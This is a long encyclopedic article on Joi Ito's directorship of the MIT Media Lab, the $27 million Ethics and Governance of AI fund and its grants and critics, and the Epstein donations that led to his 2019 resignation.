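# Joi Ito, the MIT Media Lab and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

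## Ito at the Media Lab and the founding of the AI fund, 2011 to 2017

Joichi "Joi" Ito, a Japanese internet entrepreneur and investor, directed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab, a research laboratory for technology, media and design, from 2011 to 2019. While there, he became a public voice on how society should handle artificial intelligence. In January 2017 he helped launch the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, a $27 million pool for research, teaching and grants at the Media Lab, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and elsewhere. He resigned from MIT in September 2019 over money the lab had taken from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. He has been president of Chiba Institute of Technology in Japan since July 2023.

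MIT announced Ito's appointment in April 2011, when he was 44. According to MIT News, he had founded the company that became Digital Garage, a listed Japanese internet firm, run Japan's first commercial internet service provider, and invested early in more than 40 companies, including Flickr and Twitter. He chaired Creative Commons, the non-profit whose licences let people share creative work legally, and had earlier been its chief executive. He was already an affiliate of the Harvard centre that would later share the AI fund.

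Ito had no university degree. He had dropped out twice, from computer science at Tufts and from physics at Chicago, according to *The new new thing*, Corbyn's (2011) profile of the lab for Times Higher Education. Nicholas Negroponte, the lab's co-founder and a member of the search committee, told Corbyn that the choice was deliberate: "I believe we have become too 'academic'." Ito (2011) recalled on his blog that Megan Smith, an old friend, asked him about the job during a conversation at an Oxford conference, while she was emailing Negroponte about it. The committee considered 250 candidates, according to Xconomy's *Joi Ito Will Put MIT Media Lab Back on World Stage* (2011), which also included a description of Ito as "a natural fundraiser".

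### How the lab pays for itself

That last quality mattered because of how the Media Lab is funded. Negroponte and Jerome Wiesner, a former president of MIT, opened the lab in 1985 as both an academic department and a research laboratory. At the time, about 80 percent of MIT's funding came from government. The Media Lab instead drew about 80 percent of its funding from companies, according to *The Practice of Change* (Ito, 2018), the doctoral thesis Ito completed for Keio University in Japan while running the lab. Much of the founding money came from the heads of Japanese electronics firms who felt indebted to Wiesner for helping rebuild their country's research.

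A company joins the Media Lab by paying an annual fee, which goes into a common pool that no member can direct to a particular project. Members may use the lab's inventions without paying royalties and may visit to see work in progress. The director divides the pool among about 25 research groups, which spend their share almost entirely as they like. In most university laboratories, each professor writes grant proposals and answers to the funder for the results, but at the Media Lab much of that burden falls on the director. If the director stops selling memberships, everybody's research shrinks. Xconomy's *Joi Ito Named to Take Over MIT Media Lab* (2011) listed recruiting new sponsors and persuading old ones to renew as part of the job.

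When Ito arrived, the research groups had a combined annual budget of roughly $30 million, according to Corbyn, with slightly more than 60 percent coming from industry. More than 70 companies were paying between $200,000 and $750,000 a year. By 2018 Ito put the total at about $75 million, most of it still from members. The two totals may not cover the same things, but that would not explain so large an increase.

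Ito brought in more money partly by raising the lab's basic fee from $200,000, where it had stood for fifteen years, to $250,000. The lab lost a significant number of members but later replaced them. He also began calling funders "members" instead of "sponsors" to present them as colleagues rather than bosses. He rebuilt the accounts as well. After his first year, an expected surplus vanished, and he found a hidden liability of millions of dollars in MIT's books. He wrote that the accounting system left the lab's finances "completely opaque" to both the lab and MIT's central finance office. Nobody traced the liability, and the lab and MIT agreed to reset the accounts to zero as of the day he took the job.

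### Extended intelligence and society in the loop

Ito was used to thinking in terms of networks, and in his first long statement on AI he applied that habit to the mind. He wrote the essay in February 2016 with Kevin Slavin, a colleague at the lab, and reprinted it in the thesis. It begins with an old split in computing. In 1963 John McCarthy set up a laboratory at Stanford to build a thinking machine, while Douglas Engelbart began work on computers that would help small groups of scientists and engineers think better. Ito and Slavin argued that intelligence has always resided in networks of people and tools, outside any individual brain. On this view, which they called extended intelligence, a machine that learns is another part of a network that already thinks, not a rival mind.

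Ito therefore wanted the Media Lab to work on the connections between machines and people, while most AI money went into making machines smarter. The favourite example was chess, where Ito and Slavin reported that teams of humans and computers beat both the strongest players and the best programs. Such an example holds only while the human partner adds something the program lacks. Their argument also has a gap, because one part of a network can come to dominate the rest even when intelligence is spread across it. Ito and Slavin did raise the possibility of a collective intelligence going "horribly wrong", but replied only that neither better machine learning nor a moratorium on research would prevent it.

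In a blog post that June, Ito (2016) discussed who should steer such a system. He took the phrase "society in the loop" from Iyad Rahwan, a Media Lab professor who had been polling the public on what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. The phrase is a variation on "human in the loop", an established term for designs in which a person with relevant expertise helps train a machine or checks its decisions.

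Ito used the courts as his test case. At a meeting of technologists, philosophers and clergy, he and others had proposed letting machines replace judges in decisions such as bail and parole, because machines would probably be more accurate. The philosopher and several of the clergy objected that society needs human judges, even if they are less accurate. One response would be to keep human judges and give them machines as assistants. But Ito thought judges might become complacent and accept the machine's output without question, and experience in medicine and aviation suggested that people also wrongly overrule machines often enough to do harm. The alternative was to have the public train the machine, and test and audit its behaviour, until people accepted it as a fair proxy for their values, much as citizens accept a government they feel they control.

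With a human in the loop, a single operator corrects individual decisions, whereas society in the loop is meant to settle what the system should aim for and whose values count when they conflict. Rahwan reserved the term for what he called governance algorithms. His examples, in a passage reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Society-in-the-Loop*, are software that controls billions of self-driving cars or filters the news that billions of citizens read. He developed the idea as an "algorithmic social contract" in a paper the following year, *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017).

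Ito thought public control might settle who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone, because a public that had shaped the car's behaviour could accept responsibility for it. He conceded that the audit would be hard, since nobody can read a trained model the way a programmer reads a list of rules. A commenter on the post raised the more awkward problem that the public includes trolls and bigots, so somebody has to decide which opinions the machine should learn from. The post gives no procedure for deciding this. Ito later moved away from the courtroom example, and by 2018 he was arguing that prediction, when used against vulnerable people, transfers freedom from the disadvantaged to those in power. This position came out of research the fund paid for.

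These ideas reached a much larger audience in October 2016, when President Barack Obama guest-edited an issue of Wired and chose Ito as his partner for a conversation about AI. MIT News described the conversation as running from cybersecurity and self-driving cars to the lack of diversity in technology. In an extract published in Chorus.fm's *Barack Obama on AI, Medical Research, Self Driving Cars*, Obama distinguished the general AI of science fiction from the specialised kind already "seeping into our lives". In a passage that Alberto (2016) posted to a mailing list, Ito said that the core computer science was the work of "a predominately male gang of kids, mostly white", who were more at ease with computers than with people. He said many of them hoped that a general AI would spare everyone the mess of politics.

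### "Resisting Reduction"

Ito turned that remark into a manifesto a year later. *Resisting Reduction* (Ito, 2017) addressed the singularity, the idea that AI will improve exponentially until it surpasses human beings and makes their efforts insignificant. He published the essay as a draft for open comment in the Journal of Design and Science, a joint venture of the Media Lab and MIT Press, and posted the full text on his blog.

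In *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, Ito began his argument with biology. Cells and organisms exchange many "currencies", such as glucose and oxygen, each useful only to certain processes. No single currency can be exchanged for all the others, and the ecosystem regulates itself because the output of one process feeds another. Modern society, Ito argued, runs on money and power alone. In his view, an institution that maximises one quantity loses sight of its purpose, and he compared such companies to cancers, which grow without regard to the body around them. He saw belief in the singularity as the same worship of growth applied to computing, and called it a new religion that flatters people whom computers have made rich.

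Against the forecast itself he set the S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. The thesis gives the standard formula:

S(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

When x is far below zero, the denominator is close to 1, so S(x) is nearly the exponential eˣ. When x is large, S(x) flattens out just under 1. Someone who has seen only the early part of the curve cannot tell whether it is an exponential or an S-curve. Ito argued that singularity believers see the steep part and assume it has no end, whereas growth in nature runs into limits.

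Ito called instead for "Humility over Control". He argued that designers are part of the systems they design, so they should stop trying to optimise from outside and aim at flourishing, which he described as a measure of vigour and health rather than scale or power. He drew on Donella Meadows, a systems researcher who held that changing a system's goals has more effect than changing its rules. Ito thought goals come from culture, so he put more hope in music and the arts than in legislation.

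The essay's S-curve argument is the part most open to criticism. If early data cannot distinguish an exponential from an S-curve, they also cannot show where the S-curve will flatten, and it might do so only after machines have far surpassed human ability. Ito's point counts against infinite extrapolation, which is the weakest version of the view he was attacking, and his description of believers as a cult concerns their motives, not their forecast. His proposed remedy, a "flourishing function" for designers to increase, sounds much like a new master currency. Although he asked for a diverse array of measures, he did not say how to choose when they conflict.

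A reader on the forum of Boing Boing's *A new draft of Resisting Reduction, a manifesto against the Singularity* (2017) objected that specific powerful people make decisions, not ways of thinking. Ito could answer, drawing on Meadows, that those people absorbed their goals from somewhere and that replacing them leaves the goals in place. That answer is fair, but it offers little to anyone who wants to restrain a particular company this year. In his thesis, Ito admits that when a long-serving researcher asked him "When are we too big?", he realised he had been preaching the limits of growth while proudly reporting the lab's own growth.

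He kept to the position for the rest of his time at MIT. In June 2018 he announced a Council on Extended Intelligence with the standards arm of the engineering association IEEE, and in 2019 his article *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future* repeated the charge of religion. His later writing on AI is thinner and more practical. *Changing the Future of Japan*, his message to students as a university president, dwells on Japan's shortage of engineers and mentions AI only in passing. In spring 2026 his blog ran a post under the name of jibot, an AI agent that maintains Ito's personal wiki of some 4,300 files, while Ito keeps the final say over what goes in. This arrangement closely matches his idea of extended intelligence, but the tone has changed. The post is positive about software that keeps improving itself in the background by reading other people's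 designs, with a human reviewing the changes for taste, and it does not mention public control or the dangers of unchecked growth.

### The fund

Ito was still working out these views when he got the chance to put money behind some of them. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and the arts, announced the AI fund with its partners on January 10, 2017. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, each committed $10 million, according to Omidyar Network's launch release (2017). Knight committed $5 million, and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and Jim Pallotta, founder of the investment company Raptor Group, added $1 million each. Two technology fortunes supplied nearly three quarters of the total. In his thesis, Ito describes a $26 million fund and names himself as one of four people who raised it,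 with Hoffman, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain and Knight's president, Alberto Ibargüen.

The fund's stated purpose was to bring the humanities and social sciences into the development of AI, so that engineers and companies would not shape it alone. The release listed possible topics, including how to build moral values into a design and what controls would limit harm without stifling invention. Ito asked how to train machines without having them "perpetuate and amplify the same human biases that plague society". The founders promised fellowships, public meetings and applied research, but did not promise to support or oppose any particular law.

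The Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center became the "anchor institutions", the fund's academic bases. Harvard Law School described them as taking the lead in fostering the research. They also helped to govern the money. Under the release, Hoffman, Omidyar Network and Knight would form a board together with the two centres, and that board would distribute the awards. The Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* named eight principals:

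- from the donors, Ibargüen, Hoffman and Omidyar
- from the Media Lab, Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi, who directed its ethics initiative
- from the Berkman Klein Center, Zittrain and its executive director, Urs Gasser
- Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland

Half of the principals came from the two institutions that were to receive the largest portion of the funding, and Ito's thesis confirms that those institutions received it. Only Citron came from neither a donor nor an anchor institution. Outsiders could not compete for grants on equal terms because the fund planned no open call for proposals, though it invited interested researchers to get in touch. The board intended to appoint expert advisers, and MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* mentioned Daniela Rus, the head of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and the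 MIT physicist Max Tegmark.

"Instead of setting up an institution, we've decided to create a dynamic network," Ito said in the same announcement. A network cannot easily hold $27 million, so the founders placed the fund with the Miami Foundation, a community charity with experience managing money for Knight. In this arrangement, usually called fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and looks after the money for a project that has no legal body of its own. The Miami Foundation handled financial oversight and daily administration, while the board still chose whom to fund.

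Ito's roles overlapped more than those of the other principals. He was a trustee of the Knight Foundation at the time and held several other outside board seats. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Joichi Ito* also lists the boards of The New York Times Company, Sony and the MacArthur Foundation, another large grant-maker, which he had joined in 2012. He helped to oversee a foundation that was paying into the fund, helped to run the fund, and directed a laboratory that the fund supported. Ibargüen, who dealt with him as a donor to the fund, answered in his main job to a board of trustees that included Ito.

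Overlaps like this are common in a small field, and Knight's $5 million was less than a fifth of the pool. The launch documents do not show whether Ito took part in Knight's decision to give. The usual safeguard is a rule that members disclose their interests and leave the room when their own institution's grant is discussed. Neither the release, the FAQ nor MIT's announcement states such a rule. The board or the foundations may have had one internally, but in January 2017 outsiders had no published procedure to check the grants against.

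## What the initiative paid for, what it produced and who objected

The fund announced its first grants on July 10, 2017. Omidyar Network reported that the round totalled $7.6 million for nine organisations. The two anchor institutions received $5.9 million for work on media, criminal justice and self-driving cars, and seven other groups shared $1.7 million. John Bracken of the Knight Foundation told TechCrunch that the fund had looked for projects that would build networks across fields and complement the anchors. The Media Lab reposted the TechCrunch report as *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT*. Every grantee had work due within twelve months.

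The announcement gave no amounts for the seven smaller recipients. The nearest figures are each grantee's total for the whole period, listed in Etulain, Barry and Horváth's (2022) evaluation of the initiative for the Miami Foundation. Together the seven received $1.86 million, so most of their money must have come in the first round.

| Recipient | Work announced in July 2017 | Total over the whole period |
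|---|---|---|
| AI Now, New York | Bias, data collection and healthcare as AI enters critical infrastructure | $662,000 |
| ITS Rio, Rio de Janeiro | AI in Latin America, and a symposium on inclusion | $280,021 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Making AI systems interpretable, as new European data law approached | $252,291 |
| Access Now, Brussels | Practical guidelines for the same law | $200,000 |
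| Data & Society, New York | The human labour hidden inside automated systems | $200,000 |
| FAT ML | A research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency | $166,714 |
| Digital Asia Hub, Hong Kong | Workshops and case studies on AI in Asia | $100,000 |

### The whole $27 million

Etulain and colleagues traced $23,325,884 to 39 grantees, about 86 percent of the $27 million announced. They put the amount raised at $26 million, the figure Ito also used. Their list of donors omits Jim Pallotta, whose $1 million would explain the difference between the two totals. They do not account for the remaining $2.7 million of the $26 million, though some of it probably went to running costs.

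The Berkman Klein Center received $8.3 million in three annual grants, and the Media Lab received $6.2 million in two. Together they received 62 percent of the grant money. Other parts of Harvard received a further $1.3 million, which brought the combined share of Harvard and MIT to about two thirds.

Most of the rest, $8.1 million, went to "network grants". A steering committee of 18 people, six of whom could vote, began advising on grants in October 2017 and hired Tim Hwang as director. Hwang and the anchor institutions found candidates through their own contacts, because the founders wanted to move quickly with little formal process. The largest of these grants, $750,000, helped start The Markup, a newsroom that investigates how powerful institutions use technology. Hwang is also listed as a grantee for COGSEC, a 2021 online conference on disinformation. Etulain and colleagues report grants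 of $400,000 each to Hwang and the University of Texas at Austin, but two grants of that size do not fit within their own total for network grants.

The initiative held only one open competition for funding, the "AI and the News" challenge. It opened in September 2018 with $750,000, about 3 percent of what the initiative gave away. It drew more than 500 applications, half of them from outside the United States, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Meet the 66 finalists in the AI and the News Open Challenge* (2018). Hwang named the seven winners in March 2019 in *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge*, and each received between $75,000 and $150,000. Tattle, in India, built tools for checking rumours on WhatsApp, and the Rochester Institute of Technology worked on detecting faked video. Chequeado in Argentina and the Seattle Times reported on automation, while journalists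 at the City University of New York trained community reporters to cover it. MuckRock and Legal Robot built software for reading government documents.

The initiative made its last dated awards in 2019, when 32 projects were running at once, and the final project finished in 2022. By then the grantees had produced more than 250 publications and 21 pieces of software. The anchor institutions also taught a joint course on the ethics and governance of AI, which they no longer appeared to offer in 2022. They ran Assembly, a fellowship that brought together industry engineers, academics and regulators' staff. The Berkman Klein Center briefed staff from 36 state attorney general offices.

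The influence of this work is harder to judge. In a random sample of 45 academic works, a third had at least 100 citations and nearly a third had five or fewer. Ten grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or company practice, but most of that evidence came from the grantees themselves. They gave 25 of the evaluators' 30 interviews, and only eight of 37 answered the survey. One of the better supported cases is a paper on fairness from the Oxford Internet Institute, because Amazon itself credited the paper for the bias tests it added to its cloud software. The evaluators also found no sustained collaboration between the two anchor institutions, although such collaboration had been much of the reason for pairing them.

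### Courts and risk scores

Ito co-wrote one of the initiative's most pointed papers, *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017), with Jonathan Zittrain of the Berkman Klein Center and three others. They acknowledged the fund's support and presented the work in early 2018 at the fairness conference that the fund was also paying for.

Their subject was the risk assessment tool, a statistical score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants because its errors fell more heavily on them. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same probability of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims could be true, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot have both the same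 meaning and the same error rates for each group.

Barabas and colleagues thought this argument was stuck on the wrong question. American courts have used some form of risk assessment since the 1920s, at first to choose a treatment. In the 1970s designers began using regression, a method that finds which facts about a person best predict an outcome, and relied on facts that nobody can change, such as age and criminal record. Later tools added factors that staff could try to change, such as jobs and drug use, but kept the same statistics. Regression picks out factors that correlate with reoffending, whether or not they cause it.

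The paper's best illustration concerns policing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people leave jail, 100 for a heavily policed district and 100 for a lightly policed one. In the first district, 80 people resent the police, and officers re-arrest half of the 100, resentful or not. In the second, 20 resent the police, and officers re-arrest one person in ten, again regardless of resentment. Across both districts, officers re-arrest 42 of the 100 resentful people and 18 of the other 100. Resentment seems to more than double the risk, so a tool trained on these records would weight it heavily, and a probation officer might prescribe therapy. But there would still be 60 re-arrests if therapy removed all the resentment, whereas policing the first district as lightly as the second would reduce the total to 20.

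Barabas and colleagues therefore argue that courts should find out what works by changing something and watching the result, ideally in a randomised trial. They cite a trial in Philadelphia in which light supervision of low-risk offenders reduced new crime more than intensive supervision did. They would use machine learning only to suggest causes to test. They also apply the argument to bail, which is usually treated as pure forecasting, because detention itself changes people's lives. One study they cite found that high bail increased reoffending in the long run.

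This is a strong objection to using a predictive score as a treatment plan, but a weaker one to prediction itself. A judge who must decide tonight whether to release someone cannot wait for an experiment, and the Philadelphia researchers had to identify who was low-risk before they could test anything. A judge also cannot reduce patrols, and even if one could, fewer arrests might only mean that officers saw less of the crime that took place.

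The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative still built on the paper. It listed causal modelling among the research questions on its website, and its two anchor institutions drafted a letter urging Massachusetts legislators to study pretrial scores more thoroughly. According to the institutions, legislators changed the bill accordingly. In 2019 Barabas and other researchers issued a statement on the "technical flaws" of pretrial tools.

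### The Moral Machine

The initiative's most famous project, the Moral Machine, grew out of Iyad Rahwan's polling on self-driving cars. The website shows a driverless car with failed brakes and asks the visitor to choose between two outcomes, such as killing three pedestrians or swerving and killing the passenger. Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts organisation that exhibited the project, credits the fund with supporting it. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

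The characters vary from one dilemma to the next in age, number, sex, social status and other respects, which lets the researchers isolate the effect of each. For age, the measure is:

ΔP = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

Here P is the share of dilemmas in which visitors spared the characters, averaged over everything else that varied. A difference of zero would mean that age had no effect. The largest effects were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues also found three broad clusters of countries, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. Differences between countries correlated with their institutions and culture. The preference for the young, for example, was weaker in the Eastern cluster.

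Many engineers thought the exercise was irrelevant because, they argued, a car almost never faces a choice between two certain deaths, cannot tell a doctor from a thief, and should simply brake. Rahwan and two co-authors responded in a 2019 article that compared the problem to the bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects the people inside and makes a collision worse for anyone outside. Drivers who fit bull bars don't choose a victim, but over many crashes the bars shift deaths from one group to another. A self-driving car's software does something similar whenever it sets how much room to leave a cyclist beside a truck.

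That reply is a better defence of the topic than of the experiment. Someone's choice between a child and a pensioner, when one must die, reveals little about how much extra risk to cyclists they would accept for a safer ride. The sample was also self-selected. And a majority may want something the law should refuse. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, for example, had ruled out choosing victims by age or sex, although the Media Lab reported to the fund that one commission member had called the project important to the drafting of the commission's guidelines. Awad and colleagues claimed only that such data could inform the principles for machines.

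Researchers now put the dataset's dilemmas to language models, a use its designers did not plan. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models come closer to human preferences. The relationship follows a power law, so multiplying a model's size by a given factor shrinks the gap between its preferences and those of humans by a fixed proportion. This holds after controlling for model family and reasoning ability. However, the result measures how well models imitate visitors to a website, and the three clusters leave open which humans a model should resemble.

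### Counting principles

For the Berkman Klein Center's more modest Principled AI project, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues (2020) compared 36 prominent documents setting out AI principles from companies, governments and campaigners. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Ben Green (2021) used their count to show how quickly such documents had multiplied, from two in 2014 to 16 in 2018. Nearly all covered similar themes, especially fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency.

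Fjeld and colleagues saw a consensus forming. Green found the agreement "almost eerie" and thought it superficial, since people who endorse fairness may still disagree about whether the police should have facial recognition. The map was useful to anyone drafting another set of principles, and the center reported that its advice had contributed to the OECD's principles, which 42 countries adopted. Legislators have since turned to binding rules. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime.

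### Ochigame's charge

Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group and left in August 2019, just after Ito first apologised over Epstein. In December Ochigame argued in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), published in The Intercept, that the talk of ethical AI, which Ito had done much to promote, was "aligned strategically with a Silicon Valley effort" to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Others had already made a similar complaint, but Ochigame could add evidence from inside. In April 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger had accused companies of building an industry of "ethics washing", as reported in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019).

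According to Ochigame, technology companies are comfortable with voluntary principles and can accept mild legal regulation, but they fight bans. A compulsory bias test for facial recognition, for example, is a mild rule that large firms can easily afford to follow. Research on making a system fairer suits these companies because it starts from the premise that somebody will use the system.

The main evidence concerns California's Senate Bill 10, which replaced cash bail with a system that relied more on risk assessment tools and required the state's Judicial Council to address bias in them. In November 2018 the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded two years earlier, asked its academic members, including the Media Lab, to contribute to a statement to the council. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated the tools' flaws as a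 technical problem that better data could solve. Their own research had led them to oppose the tools altogether. The final version still set out minimum requirements for using the tools, but added that many experts thought nobody could justly be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

The group urged Ito to leave the Partnership, but the lab stayed in. Ito shared some of the group's frustration, and wrote to the hedge fund manager David Siegel that "they water down stuff we try to say" about algorithms that work badly.

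Anyone can check the bill, the final statement and the lab's membership. The emails are public only in the extracts Ochigame chose, though they are specific and name their recipients. Ochigame is the only source for other parts of the account, including a remark by Ito that he had advised the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt on which ethicists to fund. Ochigame also writes that Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and of the Partnership, met in January 2019 and discussed how AI ethics had become "whitewashing". An email from Ito before the meeting partly supports this. In it, he used nearly the same word, but also credited Suleyman with having wanted something "much more substantive".

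Neither man responded to The Intercept's requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. The Partnership's director had told Congress earlier in 2018 that it was merely a resource for policymakers. Etulain and colleagues record that Access Now, one of the initiative's grantees, resigned from the Partnership in 2020, writing that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies".

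So the complaint about the Partnership has support from outside Ito's group, but there is much less support for the larger claim that a corporate lobby "conjured" the field of AI ethics. Ochigame concedes that none of the big companies in the Partnership sold pretrial tools, so they had little direct profit to protect in California. ProPublica's investigation, a work of journalism, did more than most things to start the argument over fairness. Senate Bill 10 never took effect, because the bail industry forced a referendum and California's voters rejected the law in November 2020, which left cash bail in place.

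Some of the initiative's grants also fit the charge poorly. It gave $500,000 to the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, which used the money to hire a policy lawyer and helped win local bans on government use of facial recognition. Ochigame says the industry most wants to prevent such bans. Another $235,000 went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigned for a New York City law forcing the police to disclose their surveillance technology. However, those two grants make up about 3 percent of the total, and Amazon's bias tests are a good example of the technical adjustment that Ochigame thinks companies prefer.

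Some scholars accept that ethics washing happens but think the critics have drawn the wrong lesson. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, argued in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that people had begun to confuse moral philosophy with the ethics boards and codes that companies use as cover. If critics dismiss both, she argued, they lose the means to explain what is wrong with the codes. Green is closer to Ochigame, and calls much of tech ethics toothless and easy for companies to absorb. But he also thinks people are still disputing what ethics requires and who gets to decide. At the Media Lab, Ito held much of the power to decide. He co-wrote the case against predictive scores and kept the lab in the Partnership.

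## The Epstein money, the resignation and MIT's inquiry, 2013 to 2020

As director, Ito also chose which donors to pursue, and in 2013 he began seeking money from Jeffrey Epstein. Epstein had pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to two felonies, one of them procuring a person under 18 for prostitution, and had served 13 months in jail. The fullest account of his dealings with MIT is *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020). It is known as the Goodwin Procter report, after the law firm where the three worked, which MIT hired when the story broke. The inquiry held 73 interviews with 59 people and drew on more than 610,000 emails and other documents.

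### How MIT let the money in

Linda Stone, a former member of the lab's advisory council, introduced Ito to Epstein in February 2013 at a TED conference in California. On March 2 Ito asked two staff members to look Epstein up in MIT's donor database. Two days later one of them sent Ito a link to Epstein's Wikipedia page and warned that Epstein "might not be an individual the Lab should work with". Ito kept asking people he considered influential about Epstein. Nicholas Negroponte, the lab's co-founder, replied that he knew Epstein well and added, "I would take Berlusconi's money, so why not Jeff."

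In May Epstein sent $100,000 that nobody had asked for. MIT's fundraising office noticed the name, and Jeffrey Newton, the vice president in charge of fundraising, prepared to return the money. Ito met Newton on June 24 to argue for keeping it. By Newton's account, Ito suggested several ways for Epstein to get money to MIT, including swapping donations with someone else's foundation to hide the source.

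Newton then settled on a compromise with two other vice presidents, the general counsel Gregory Morgan and the treasurer Israel Ruiz. All three had received a link to the Wikipedia page, though Morgan said he never opened it. MIT would keep the $100,000 and accept more from Epstein on these terms:

- MIT would record each gift as anonymous, and Epstein would not publicise it
- the gifts would be relatively small
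- the gifts would be unrestricted

MIT had no policy on controversial donors, so the three broke no rule. But nobody the lawyers interviewed could remember another case in which MIT, rather than the donor, had insisted on anonymity.

These terms soon weakened in practice. Epstein's websites advertised his support for the Media Lab, and in 2014 his foundation claimed credit for an MIT children's coding project that he had not funded. When Reuters asked about the connection in January 2015, the lab denied the false claims but did not mention that it had taken other money from him. Every gift after the first was meant for a particular researcher, which is hard to reconcile with the term "unrestricted". The gifts were also supposed to be "small", but Ruiz told Ito in December 2014 that gifts under $10 million would be acceptable, and in 2017 he and Morgan were working with a limit of $5 million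 a year.

### What Epstein paid for and what he got

Epstein never came near those limits. He made six gifts to the Media Lab, worth $525,000 in all, and none exceeded $150,000.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | $100,000 | For Ito to spend at his discretion |
| November 2013 | $150,000 | Research by Joscha Bach |
| July and September 2014 | $150,000 in two gifts | Research by Joscha Bach |
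| 2015 and 2017 | $125,000 in two gifts | Research by Neri Oxman |

Epstein introduced Ito to Bach, an AI researcher from Germany, and the lab hired Bach largely because Epstein was subsidising the cost. Ito introduced Oxman, a professor at the lab, to Epstein on campus. Outside the lab, Epstein gave $225,000 for the work of Seth Lloyd, an MIT professor of mechanical engineering. In 2012 Lloyd kept Epstein's name from the staff who processed the first of those gifts. Epstein had told Lloyd he was sending two payments "to see if the line jingles". Epstein's gifts to MIT totalled $850,000, including $100,000 given for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 2002, before Epstein faced any criminal charges.

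Epstein put more than twice as much into Ito's private ventures as into the lab. He invested $250,000 in a company formed to commercialise MIT technology and $1 million in a $9 million fund that Ito managed. In January 2018 Ito asked him for another $5 million to $15 million for a separate fund but did not get it. The investments gave Ito a personal reason to stay on good terms with a donor whose gifts he was asking MIT to accept. Braceras and colleagues mention the investments in a footnote and do not say whether the vice presidents knew about them.

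Ito hoped for far larger gifts to the lab. He proposed that Epstein pay for a centre on deception in evolutionary biology, a professorship named after Minsky, a $12 million fellowship programme and, in 2018, $1.5 million of research into whether plants think and communicate. In 2014 the two also discussed a gift of up to $5 million, which Ito said the John Templeton Foundation might match. Epstein paid for none of these.

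Epstein visited the campus at least nine times between June 2013 and April 2017, mostly at Ito's invitation and mostly to discuss research with professors. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman joined one meeting in July 2013, and two students working on digital currency met Epstein in October 2015. The lawyers found no sign that MIT's central administration knew of any visit. On the day of Minsky's memorial in March 2016, Ito kept Epstein in his own office, away from the ceremony and reception. When a staff member objected to another visit in December 2017, Ito wrote that she "can have input but she shouldn't be deciding". After that, Ito stopped inviting Epstein to campus but still met him elsewhere.

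In November 2018 the Miami Herald published an investigation of Epstein's lenient plea deal. Ito told friends and family that he had distanced himself from Epstein, but he went on seeking money from him into 2019. In February 2019, however, Ito's staff refused $25,000 that Epstein had first given to Arizona State University, and began returning it before consulting Ito. One of them argued that the lab would look hypocritical if it kept the money, because it had just given its Disobedience Award to leaders of the #MeToo movement. Ito agreed, and apologised to Epstein.

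No evidence has emerged that any of Epstein's money reached the AI fund. Ito and Hoffman were connected to both, but that does not show a financial link. The inquiry traced Epstein's gifts to MIT, and none went to the fund or the work it supported. Goodwin Procter did not examine the Miami Foundation, which held the fund. However, the donors named at the launch account for the whole $27 million, and Epstein is not among them.

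### August and September 2019

Federal prosecutors charged Epstein with sex trafficking in July 2019, and he died in jail in August. On August 15 Ito published *My apology regarding Jeffrey Epstein*, in which he took "full responsibility for my error in judgment" and said he had never seen evidence of the crimes. He promised to raise as much money for trafficking survivors as Epstein had given the lab, and to return the money Epstein had invested in his funds, but he gave no amounts.

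Ethan Zuckerman, who directed the lab's Center for Civic Media, had already decided to leave. His group worked on social justice and the inclusion of marginalised people, and he wrote in *On me, and the Media Lab* (2019) that it was hard to do such work "with a straight face" at a place that had disguised its relationship with Epstein. In 2014 he had turned down an invitation from Ito to meet Epstein and urged Ito not to meet him either. J. Nathan Matias, who studies how to protect women and other vulnerable people from online abuse, gave a similar reason for leaving in *Leaving the MIT Media Lab* (2019).

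Köver and Fanta say in *NPP 184 with Lawrence Lessig* that about 250 friends and colleagues signed a petition supporting Ito. At a lab-wide meeting on September 4, Negroponte said he would still advise taking the money. One person sobbed and another told Negroponte to shut up, WBUR (2019) reported.

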